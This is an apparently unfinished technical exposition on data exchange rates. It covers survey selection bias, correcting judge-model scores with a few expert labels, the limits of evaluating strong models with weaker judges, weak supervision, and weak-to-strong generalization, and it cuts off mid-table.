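Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. The *data defect correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. The three factors represent data quality, data quantity and the difficulty of the problem. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample in which the recorded answers are true.

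Setting the squared error equal to that of a random sample gives the effective sample size, which is approximately

(f/(1 − f)) × (1/ρ²)

Meng used a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump. Meng then calculated that a sample of 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) with the same ρ would be worth about 400 randomly chosen voters, since the first factor is 1/99 and the second is 40,000.

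Even a correlation of 0.005 can do damage, and a small difference in response rates is enough to produce it. Suppose half of all voters support a candidate, and 0.95% of supporters answer the survey compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The survey then puts support at 47.5%, an error of 2.5 points, which is also the typical error of a random sample of 400. But the usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers would be less than a tenth of a point, so the survey would look extremely precise.

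This is the same ceiling as in the surrogate model. One answer has a variance of 0.25, and dividing that by the square of the bias, 0.025², gives 400. If twice as many people in each group answered, the survey result would still be 47.5%, so 4.6 million answers would also be worth about 400.

Analysts cannot estimate ρ from the sample alone, because it contains only people who responded. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, review ways to use outside information to reduce this correlation. Analysts can give more weight to people from groups that rarely respond, or predict the answers of everyone who did not respond. Some methods combine the two and work if either the model of who responds or the model of the answers is right. But these corrections can fail if people's decisions to respond depend on something nobody recorded.

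### The vaccine-survey dispute

Very large surveys can rarely be checked, but surveys of COVID-19 vaccination could be, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept records of vaccinations. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with these records. By May 2021, a survey that recruited about 250,000 respondents a week through Facebook overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points at that time, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

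In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. Its weighting ignored education, and people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. But weighting alone does not explain the difference in accuracy. The Census survey adjusted for education and race and was still far off. The small panel remained much more accurate even when Bradley and colleagues reweighted it using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did.

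Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, objected to an earlier version of this analysis. They help run the Facebook survey, and they argued that its purpose was to detect trends and local outbreaks, not to estimate a national average. They calculated how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did. Dividing its 250,000 weekly answers by the size of the equivalent random sample gives an exchange rate for each purpose:

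| Purpose | Equivalent random sample | Survey answers per random answer |
|---|---|---|
| National rate, April 2021 | fewer than 10 | more than 25,000 |
| Ranking states, early in the campaign | over 70,000 | under 4 |
| Ranking states, late March | about 4,000 | about 63 |
| Ranking states, summer | 15,000–20,000 | 13–17 |

Reinhart and Tibshirani are right on this point, because the same answers were nearly worthless for one purpose and valuable for another. Meng had also written that data quality depends on the purpose of a study.

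The survey was less clearly successful at tracking trends. Reinhart and Tibshirani defended it by arguing that a stable bias cancels out when we compare one week with the next. But the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the rise in vaccinations. They showed that this can happen without any change in who responds. If people willing to be vaccinated are also more willing to answer surveys, the error grows as more of them get the vaccine. The survey can then show the right direction for a trend but the wrong size.

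They also objected that the identity ignores measurement error. If an intimidating interviewer got everyone in a sample to claim to be vaccinated, the calculated data defect correlation would be large even if the sample was perfectly random. The real surveys worded their questions differently, and some people may have given false answers. Bradley and colleagues reply that they calculate the effective sample size from the total error, so it remains valid whatever the cause. Their reply justifies using the effective sample size to measure how accurate the national estimate was, but it does not establish that unrepresentative respondents caused the whole error.

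A more recent case suggests that this kind of bias can last for years. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, analysed a 60,000-person survey about the 2024 US election, whose organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. After adjustment for turnout, the data defect correlation for Trump voters was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. For predicting Trump's vote share by state, each state's sample was worth only 12 to 22 random voters. The largest sample, 4,222 people in Texas, was worth 19, and the smallest, 85 people in Vermont, was worth 12.

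Chooi then corrected the 2024 estimates using the average correlation from 2016, which cut the typical error from 13 points to 5. The correction needed no new data, but it worked because the bias had changed little in eight years and could be measured against the known 2016 result.

### What carries over to user feedback

Feedback buttons work like a voluntary survey, so the same ceiling applies. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users are dissatisfied, and they are twice as likely to react as satisfied users. A third of the reactions will then be negative. Dividing the variance of one user's verdict (0.16) by the squared bias (about 0.018) gives a ceiling of nine. Three million reactions would therefore measure dissatisfaction no better than asking nine randomly chosen users, provided all nine answered honestly.

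Those nine are users rather than experts. Even if every user of the medicines assistant reacted, the company would know what users think of its answers, but not how many answers are dangerous. The gap between the reactions and the pharmacists' verdicts combines selection with measurement error, and the company has no equivalent of the CDC's records to measure it against. It would have to estimate the gap by having pharmacists check randomly chosen answers. When 2% of answers are dangerous, 300 checks give a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, so the company could not reliably detect the one-point bias that makes its reactions worth at most 196 checks.

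Comparisons may still be correct despite the bias, as the state rankings were. Suppose the company randomly assigns users to two versions of the chatbot, and the new version reduces dissatisfaction from 20% to 18%. If users' reaction habits stay the same, the share of negative reactions falls from 33.3% to 30.5%. The new version still looks better, but the improvement appears to be 2.8 points instead of 2. The comparison becomes unreliable if the new version changes who reacts, for example by leading satisfied users to press the button more often.

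Effective sample size is a poorer guide to training, because a reward model has to predict the verdict on a particular response, not the average verdict of all users. If programmers react more often than other users, the training data will contain too many programming questions, but the verdicts on those questions may still be sound. Selection does distort the verdicts when satisfied and dissatisfied users react at different rates to the same response.

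Feedback can also help within a single conversation, where there is no population average to estimate. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised responses that contained planted faults and fixed the faults more often when they had a user's feedback. However, a judge model preferred the larger model's revisions without feedback, so a developer relying on the judge's scores would have missed the benefit.

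## Using a few expert labels to correct cheap scores when evaluating a model

A biased cheap signal can still help to measure a model if experts check some of the same items. Suppose a judge model checks 30,000 of the medicines assistant's answers and flags 6.5% as dangerous. The company also draws 300 other answers at random and gives them to both the judge and the pharmacists. The judge flags 20 of these (6.7%), but the pharmacists find only 6 dangerous (2%). The judge's rate is therefore about 4.7 percentage points too high in this sample. Subtracting that from 6.5% gives an estimate that 1.8% of the assistant's answers are dangerous.

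Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. If n items have both an expert label and a judge's score, and N others have only a judge's score, the estimate is

judge's average over the N − (judge's average over the n − experts' average over the n)

This is unbiased however poor the judge is, provided the n items are a random sample from the same pool and nobody has tuned the judge on them. But a poor judge makes the estimate less precise. Its variance is

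Var(judge's score)/N + Var(judge's score − expert label)/n

The first term is small when N is large, so the precision depends mostly on how much the judge's errors vary from item to item. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Its errors have a variance of 0.051, compared with 0.0196 for the pharmacists' labels, which vary little because dangerous answers are rare. The corrected estimate is only as precise as one from 114 pharmacist checks, so the company would do better to ignore the judge and use its 300 checks alone.

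*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with an adjustable weight, λ. The estimate becomes

experts' average over the n + λ × (judge's average over the N − judge's average over the n)

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the judge flagged slightly more of the checked answers than of the others. This suggests that the random draw happened to include too many dangerous answers, so the pharmacists' 2% should come down a little. The best weight is

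Cov(judge's score, expert label) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge's score)]

which is 0.24 here. The estimate is then 1.96%, and it is as precise as 366 checks. The 30,000 judge scores are therefore worth 66 pharmacist checks, or about 460 scores per check.

In practice, the company has to estimate the weight from the same 300 checks, only six of which found anything dangerous. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) points out that an estimated weight no longer guarantees an improvement over the expert labels alone.

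Survey statisticians used this idea long before judge models existed. In double sampling, a cheap, fallible method classifies a large sample, and an accurate, expensive one classifies a small part of it. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces the unweighted estimate to survey research from 1976, and *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) matches the weighted version to another standard survey method.

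### How many expert labels the judge can save

If judge scores are practically free, the company can make N so large that it knows the judge's average almost exactly. The variance of the weighted estimate is then

[Var(expert label) − 2λ × Cov(judge's score, expert label) + λ² × Var(judge's score)] / n

With the best λ, this comes to (1 − ρ²) × Var(expert label)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the expert labels. Experts working alone would get Var(expert label)/n. The sample efficiency factor is therefore at most

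1 / (1 − ρ²)

and the share of expert labels saved is at most ρ².

| Correlation | Largest sample efficiency factor | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 98% |

A correlation of 0.7 sounds high, but it doesn't quite halve the number of expert labels needed.

The judge's scores are also worth more when the pharmacists do more checks, because each additional check makes the correction more accurate. At a correlation of 0.7, unlimited scores are worth at most 288 extra checks if the pharmacists do 300, and 2,880 if they do 3,000. In the previous section's surrogate-data model, by contrast, the ceiling didn't depend on how many real data points the developer had.

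Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same variance formula to plan studies. Suppose an evaluation needs the precision of 200 expert reviews, and a pilot study has found a squared correlation of 0.7. Kim's formula gives these combinations:

| Items the judge scores | Expert reviews needed | Reviews saved | Judge scores per review saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 92 | 108 | 3.7 |
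| 1,000 | 70 | 130 | 7.7 |
| 2,000 | 65 | 135 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 61 | 139 | 72 |
| unlimited | 60 | 140 | unlimited |

Raising the number of scored items from 2,000 to 10,000 saves fewer than four more reviews, so each additional review saved takes over 2,000 judge scores. The average exchange rate therefore starts low and rises without limit, as it did for biased training data. Whether the later scores are worth buying depends on their price.

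### Older metrics and noisy human judgements

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang tried an equivalent method before judge models existed. Their cheap scores came from automatic metrics, most of which counted the words that a system's output shared with a reference text. For the human standard, crowd workers made 10,000 judgements of machine-written summaries and answers to questions. The metrics reduced the number of human judgements needed by only 7–13%.

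The metrics often gave good answers low scores. In the question-answering task, 56% of the distinct responses were correct but scored below 0.5 on a common metric, usually because they were worded differently from the reference. For one system, that metric's correlation with the human judgements was only 0.31.

But the human judgements were also noisy, and this limits the savings even with a perfect metric. Chaganty and colleagues define γ as the variance of the noise in a single judgement divided by the variance of true quality across items. The sample efficiency factor is then

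(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

where ρ is the metric's correlation with the average of many people's judgements of each item. (If ρ is the correlation with single judgements, it already reflects the noise, and the simpler formula applies.) For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1, so even a perfect metric could only have halved the number of judgements.

When workers instead edited each summary to improve it, and the researchers measured the amount of editing, γ fell to 0.36. A perfect metric could then have given a factor of 3.8. However, an edited summary cost about $0.40, compared with about $0.15 for a rating, and the amount of editing is not quite the same as overall quality.

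Chaganty and colleagues estimated factors of 1.42 to 1.69 for the existing metrics if human judgements had no noise. A developer who finds a low correlation should therefore check how consistent the experts are before attributing it to the judge.

### The factor-two limit

Judge models are much better than word-counting metrics, but developers often use them to evaluate models at least as capable as the judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit for this case when scores are yes-or-no, such as whether an answer is correct. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half of the expert labels.

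They also proved that no unbiased method can beat the weighted correction if the experts check a random sample and the method uses only the scores, without modelling how the scores depend on the question.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a judge also makes 100 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it catches all 100 wrong answers and its mistakes are all false alarms. It then flags 200 answers, half of them wrong. The 800 unflagged answers are all correct, so they add no uncertainty, but each flagged answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. The remaining average variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge, a reduction by a factor of 1.8. As wrong answers become rarer, this best case approaches a factor of two. In the worst case, the judge misses all 100 wrong answers and flags nothing, so it saves no labels.

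A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model can save more. If it makes half as many, the limit is a factor of four, and if it makes a tenth as many, the limit is 20. The savings from a given judge therefore shrink as the models it evaluates improve. For example, suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 95% of good answers and 95% of bad ones:

| Share of answers that are bad | Largest sample efficiency factor | Expert labels saved |
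|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.1 | 80% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 61% |
| 5% | 1.8 | 45% |
| 2% | 1.3 | 25% |
| 1% | 1.2 | 14% |

The savings can be much smaller if the model has the same weaknesses as the judge. Suppose the judge marks yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key, and a new model gets right everything the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. Whenever the new model is wrong, the judge has made the same mistake and marks the answer correct. The judge marks answers wrong only on the questions where the new model has improved on it. Dorner and colleagues show that the factor is then at most 1.125. If several models are better than the judge in this way, the judge ranks them in reverse order.

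Real models don't follow this pattern perfectly, but their rankings can still change a lot. Dorner and colleagues marked ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key. Llama 3 70B gets 79% of the test right, but the resulting ranking was very different from the true one.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Developers often justify using a judge model by reporting how often it agrees with experts. But a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can still score a model up to 15 points too high or too low, if all its errors go the same way. Since this bias may differ from model to model, two models' true scores would have to be more than 30 points apart to guarantee the right order. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that the guarantee would require over 99% agreement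 on every model.

High agreement doesn't guarantee savings either. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are bad, and a judge flags 5% of the answers at random. Its average is exactly right, and it agrees with the experts 90.5% of the time, because most answers are good and it passes most answers. But its verdicts have no correlation with the experts' labels, so they can't save any of them. (The judge's lack of bias doesn't help, since the developer needs expert labels to find out that it is unbiased.)

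Balanced agreement is more informative. It averages the share of good answers that the judge passes and the share of bad answers that it rejects. The random judge scores only 50% on this measure, the same as a judge that passes everything.

But low agreement doesn't always ruin a ranking. In another MMLU test, Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that picked the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It ranked the models almost perfectly because its errors did not favour any of them.

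### Measured savings with judge models

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings on MMLU using leading models from mid-2024 as judges, with each judge's answers replacing the official answer key. The sample efficiency factor stayed below two except when the strongest models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was often well below two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it evaluated.

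They found similar results on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbots' responses to the same prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some of the six chatbots but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the factor stayed below two even when the strongest model in the comparison judged Llama 2 7B. All these figures assume unlimited judge scores, so real savings would be lower.

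These models are old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so it applies equally to newer pairs. A more capable judge can also fail to save labels for a different reason, as *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* found with GPT-5.2. The paper used votes from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' responses, to estimate how often an early version of GPT-4 Turbo beat other models. GPT-4 Turbo won 76% of the comparisons that weren't ties. GPT-5.2 agreed with the voters 72% of the time, so always choosing GPT-4 Turbo would have matched them more often.

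The correlation between GPT-5.2's verdicts and the votes was 0.18, so the sample efficiency factor was at most 1.03. In tests with 100 to 500 human votes, the weighted correction reduced the error only slightly. GPT-5.2 was much more capable than the chatbots it was judging, so the factor-two limit does not explain the small gain. The votes came from ordinary users and were noisy, and GPT-5.2 may also have used different criteria than the users did. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well GPT-5.2 would predict expert labels on questions with clear answers.

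### Ways round the limit

The factor-two limit does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, call this the "generator-verifier gap". The 95%-accurate judge in the table above saves 80% of the expert labels if the model it evaluates fails on 40% of its tasks. A developer with plenty of data for one kind of task may also be able to train a specialised judge that checks answers more accurately than the model produces them. But Chaganty and colleagues found that metrics trained to predict human judgements had trouble with systems they had not been trained on.

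A judge that gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts can also save more labels. Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B estimate the probability that each MMLU answer was correct, and this raised the factor for every model they tested. The factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which is about five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge.

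Experts can also check more items in the areas where the judge is least reliable. Kim gives an example with 1,000 items in two equal groups, where the squared correlation is 0.8 in one group and 0.3 in the other. Matching the precision of 200 expert reviews takes 33 reviews in the first group and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. In Kim's calculations, dividing reviews this way saved at most 12.9% of them, and barely more than 2% when the judge's reliability differed only moderately between the groups.

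Dividing the items might also reveal groups on which the judge is much better than the model. Dorner and colleagues looked for such groups among the 57 MMLU subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was below two in every subject. When those two models judged GPT-4, the factor was above two in six subjects for one judge and in one subject for the other.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* takes the opposite approach and ignores the judge where it is unreliable. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the text whether GPT-5.2 would agree with the human voters, and used GPT-5.2's verdicts only where agreement was likely. This reduced the error much more than the standard correction did. But training the classifier also requires human votes, which a fair comparison has to count.

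A developer could also accept some bias, since the limit covers only unbiased methods. For example, they could assume the judge is as biased on a new model as it was on the previous one, much as Chooi corrected a 2024 poll with a correlation measured in 2016. This would save many expert labels if the bias stayed the same. But a judge's bias can change a lot between models, especially when the new model is right about things the judge gets wrong.

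Vossler and colleagues found that, without any expert labels, a judge giving yes-or-no scores can rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for every model and it fails bad answers more often than good ones. It generally can't determine the models' true scores, though. With three or more possible scores, even unlimited data may not be enough to determine the ranking without further assumptions.

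Websites that rank chatbots often choose which models to compare based on earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can distort the ranking if the analysis weights every vote equally. The paper's method divides each vote by the probability that the website would choose that pair of models, so a vote on a pair with a 10% chance counts five times as much as one on a pair with a 50% chance. It then adds judge scores to make the ranking more precise.

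In simulations, the judge scores let the website compare expensive models less often, cutting its costs by up to 53% without losing precision. But Sargent and colleagues proved that if the website phases out human votes on any pair of models, it can no longer expect the usual gain in precision from more data. Their proof assumes that people's preferences are partly random, so even an excellent judge cannot predict every vote.

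## Training on many weak labels and a few expert ones

A few hundred expert labels can correct a judge model's average, because the average is a single number. Training usually takes many more labels than a pharmacist can supply by checking answers one at a time. But the pharmacist could write a rule, such as "flag any answer that suggests ibuprofen to someone who takes warfarin", for a computer to apply to every answer. This is a form of weak supervision, and researchers call the resulting labels weak labels.

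### Labelling functions and label models

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system with three stages. In the first, experts write *labelling functions*, short programs that either label an item or abstain. One task is to decide whether a sentence from a medical paper states that a chemical causes a disease. One function for this task looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It returns "true" if the chemical comes first and "false" if the disease comes first, and it abstains if the word isn't there. Other functions look up the pair in a database.

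In the second stage, a *label model* estimates how reliable each function is. It needs no expert labels, only a record of how often the functions agree. To see why this can work, suppose three functions vote on every item, beat chance, are equally reliable on both answers and make independent mistakes. Count "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and let a be twice a function's accuracy minus one. The average product of two functions' votes, c, is then a₁ × a₂, whatever the true answers are. Three functions give three such products, which is enough to solve for each function:

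a₁² = (c₁₂ × c₁₃) / c₂₃

If functions 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the products a₁a₂, a₁a₃ and a₂a₃ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then a₁ is 0.8, so function 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for function 2 and 70% for function 3.

Suppose function 1 votes "yes" on an item and the other two vote "no". A majority vote would label the item "no". Weighting the votes by each function's estimated accuracy instead gives the item a 49% chance of being a "yes", if both answers are equally common overall.

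In the third stage, an ordinary classifier trains on these probabilities. An item with a 49% chance of "yes" contributes 49% of the loss for "yes" and 51% of the loss for "no", so it barely pushes the classifier toward either answer. The classifier takes the whole item as input, so it can learn patterns that none of the functions check for. For example, all 33 functions abstained on a sentence in the medical data that described muscle weakness "after magnesium administration", but the classifier correctly identified the link.

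The label model can fail badly when functions make the same mistakes. Ratner and colleagues give an example with ten functions. Five are 99% accurate and independent, and the other five are no better than chance but always vote the same way. A label model that assumes independence treats the perfect agreement as a sign of reliability, so it rates the five useless functions as 100% accurate and the five good ones as 50%. Their system therefore searches for functions that vote alike and accounts for the correlation.

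To test whether writing rules is a good use of time, a study gave 14 biomedical researchers a day to learn to write labelling functions and use them to find married couples in news articles. Their models had an average F1 score of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for models trained on seven hours of crowd workers' labels. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. At ten seconds a label, seven hours comes to about 2,500 labels, so on this task a day of learning and writing rules usually produced a better model than 2,500 crowd labels.

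*Snorkel DryBell* (2018) reports a test of the same approach at Google. For sorting content by topic, training on 684,000 weakly labelled items worked about as well as training on 80,000 hand-labelled ones, or roughly 9 weak labels per hand label. For recognising products, 6.5 million weak labels matched about 12,000 hand labels, or roughly 540 per hand label. The second rate may be high partly because the developers used far more items than they needed, since extra weak labels add little once the classifier has learned all it can from the rules.

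However, the developers also used a hand-labelled development set while writing the functions and tuning the classifier. For topics, this set held 11,000 items, far fewer than the 80,000 hand labels that the weak labels replaced, but for products it held 14,000, which was more than the number replaced.

### Ten expert labels per class, or a thousand in all

Most methods for training on weak labels need a smaller set of expert labels, the validation set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen if developers trained on those expert labels instead. They compared five weak-supervision methods on eight English-language data sets, all using the pretrained language model RoBERTa.

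They first removed the expert-labelled validation sets, and none of the methods then did much better than the weak labels themselves. Choosing the settings with a weakly labelled validation set worked no better than choosing them at random.

They then gave each approach the same small number of expert labels. COSINE, one of the strongest weak-supervision methods, trained on the weak labels and used the expert ones for validation. The alternative ignored the weak labels and trained directly on the expert ones. With fewer than five expert labels per class, COSINE did better. With ten per class, direct training did better on three of the four text-classification tasks. On tasks that involve identifying the relation between two things, direct training took 10 to 20 labels per class to do better. For finding names in text, 50 labelled sentences were enough on one data set and 400 on the other.

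These results imply very high exchange rates. In one of the three text tasks, classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, training on 20 expert labels (ten per class) beat training on 30,000 weak labels, so the rate is above 1,500 weak labels per expert label.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, argued that the data sets were too easy because most had only a few classes of similar size and needed no specialist knowledge. They built a harder benchmark. Its tasks included sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, sorting Amazon reviews into 31 product categories, and finding eight kinds of unfair clause in terms of service. They measured the *crossover point*, the number of expert labels at which training on expert labels alone catches up with the best method that also uses weak labels.

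On four of six older data sets, the crossover point was below 200 expert labels. On the banking and Amazon tasks, it was above 1,000. On the unfair clauses, direct training had not caught up even with all 200 available expert labels. Its F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 0.35, compared with 0.58 for training on weak labels and then on the same 200 expert labels.

### What reconciles the two results

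Zhang and colleagues closely reproduced the earlier results on the data sets they re-tested, so the two papers disagree only about which tasks are typical. Much of the apparent conflict arises because one paper counts labels per class and the other counts them in total. A thousand labels across 77 types of banking question is only 13 per type, close to the ten that Zhu and colleagues found sufficient on most of their tasks. The unfair clauses are an extreme case. More than 90% of the sentences contain no unfair term, so 200 randomly chosen labels include fewer than 20 examples of all eight kinds of unfair term combined.

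The papers also use different comparisons. The figure of ten per class comes from a test in which the weak-supervision method could use expert labels only for validation. Zhang and colleagues let it train on them afterwards, which makes weak supervision harder to beat. Zhu and colleagues had also tested this, and found that simply training on weak labels and then on expert labels did at least as well as more elaborate methods. With 50 expert labels per class, the weak labels still improved results, but by less than 1% on six of the eight data sets.

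On one of the shared data sets, where the task is to sort questions into six types, the benefit of weak labels depended on the number of expert labels. In Zhang and colleagues' reproduction, training on 30 expert labels alone gave 60% accuracy, and training on weak labels first raised this to 82%. With 300 expert labels, both approaches gave 91%.

The quality of the labelling functions also matters. On a task about chemicals and proteins, Zhang and colleagues revised the existing functions with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience. One of the old functions reacted to "notable" because it contained "not". The revised functions covered slightly fewer items, but the share of their labels that were correct rose from 55% to 63%. The crossover point measured by F1 doubled from about 800 expert labels to about 1,600, though the improvement in accuracy was smaller.

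A crossover point above 1,000 does not mean that the weak labels are worth 1,000 expert labels. Their value is the horizontal gap between the two learning curves, which we can estimate from the published accuracies by drawing straight lines between the measured points. For the banking questions, with 9,003 weakly labelled items, this gives:

| Expert labels | Accuracy from expert labels alone | Accuracy with weak labels first | Expert labels needed alone for the same accuracy | Weakly labelled items per expert label saved |
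|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 24% | 57% | 250 | 49 |
| 125 | 38% | 67% | 380 | 35 |
| 250 | 57% | 75% | 500 | 36 |
| 500 | 75% | 82% | 860 | 25 |

So the weak labels were worth roughly 200 to 350 expert labels. The same calculation gives 200 to 500 for the Amazon reviews, but that task used 131,781 weakly labelled reviews, so its exchange rate is between 260 and 660 weak labels per expert label, around ten times higher. The Amazon rates are rough because the accuracy gaps on that task are often below one percentage point. The crossover points don't show the difference between the two tasks because both are given as "above 1,000".

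Rules can also be reused, an advantage that an exchange rate for one task leaves out. Zhang and colleagues machine-translated requests to a voice assistant from Chinese and Japanese into English and applied their existing English rules. It took over 1,000 expert labels in each language to match the result. However, Zhu and colleagues point out that writing good rules takes someone who knows both the subject and how to program, and that labelling a few items may be quicker. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write rules. On the unfair clauses, only 15% of the labels from its rules were right, compared with 91% for rules written by a law student. GPT-4o is now an old model, so newer ones may do better.

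Weak labels can also be limited because they are less specific than the developer needs. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the functions could only narrow a request to one of 18 broad groups, and the system then picked one of the group's specific intents at random. *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which a cheap label combines several scores into one. The saving from such labels has an upper limit even if they are free, unbiased and perfectly precise, because they don't show how the separate scores differ.

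### Weak labels for models that already know the task

A pretrained model can sometimes fill in what a weak label leaves out. In *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?*, a 2026 paper on labelling every pixel in street photographs, annotators needed 150 hours to fully outline the objects in 100 images, but only 3.6 hours to scribble on them. When a pretrained model called SAM turned the scribbles into outlines, the paper reports similar performance from 109 hours of scribbling and 4,463 hours of full outlining. Both totals correspond to about 3,000 images, so one scribbled image was worth about one fully labelled image and took about 1/42 of the time to label.

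Language models may need even less information from labels. If a model has already learned from its training text what makes an answer correct, the labels only have to identify the task. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. To study whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves, they used a small model in place of human supervisors.

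They trained a small model on true labels for a task and used it to label new examples. Then they trained a larger model on those weak labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on true labels. The *performance gap recovered* is

(accuracy with weak labels − small model's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − small model's accuracy)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large one reaches 75% with weak labels and 90% with true ones, the large model has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. This measure compares accuracies, so it does not show how many weak labels replace one true label.

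The larger models nearly always did better than their supervisors, which Burns and colleagues called *weak-to-strong generalization*. On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, models recovered anywhere from almost none of it to over 40%, depending on how far apart the two models were. When predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%.

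*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a 2025 paper, interprets these gains in terms of complementary knowledge, where each model knows things the other doesn't. Training combines what the supervisor learned from its true labels with what the larger model learned from pretraining.

But a model that trains for long enough on weak labels also learns to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited weak labels, plain training should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor and recover none of the gap. In some of their experiments, accuracy started falling before the model had seen every example once. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern with RoBERTa. Early in training, its predictions matched the true labels better than the weak ones it was learning from, but later they moved closer to the weak ones. Versions pretrained on far less text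 learned the rules' mistakes sooner.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the loss that rewards the larger model for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size. Mallen and Belrose later found that a version of the term did not help much with their smaller models.

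Newer work has produced much higher scores, but not yet a method that works reliably at scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models and a set of chatbot preferences. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents for 800 total hours, found a method that recovered 97%. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, while the second-best method made the coding results worse.

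One of the agents' methods closely resembles the label model. It starts with the strong model's untrained predictions, then adjusts them using estimates of how often the weak supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example, such as those where the supervisor has low confidence or the two models disagree. This recovered 78% of the gap in the small-scale test. But when Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance. They think the model's initial predictions were too weak to correct the labels, and that a better way of eliciting them might have helped.

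### Which labels to buy at each budget

Burns and colleagues used either weak labels or true ones for each final model. Mallen and Belrose asked how a developer should divide a budget between them. They set the price of an expert label at $1 and that of a weak label at $0.10, so the price ratio was ten. Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small model, supplied the weak labels. They trained Llama-3 8B, a much larger one, on the weak labels first and then on expert labels for different examples. (The "expert" labels were the data sets' official answers.)

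They found that the best mix of labels depends on the budget. With a small budget, a developer can't afford enough labels of either kind to finish training and should buy only weak ones. With a large budget, the developer can afford to finish training on expert labels alone and should buy no weak ones. With a budget in between, the developer should buy weak labels until they stop helping much and spend the rest on expert labels.

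The table shows their results averaged over three tasks that test reading and common sense. The last column is calculated from their rounded shares, so it is approximate.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Best accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Weak share of labels | Share of money spent on expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
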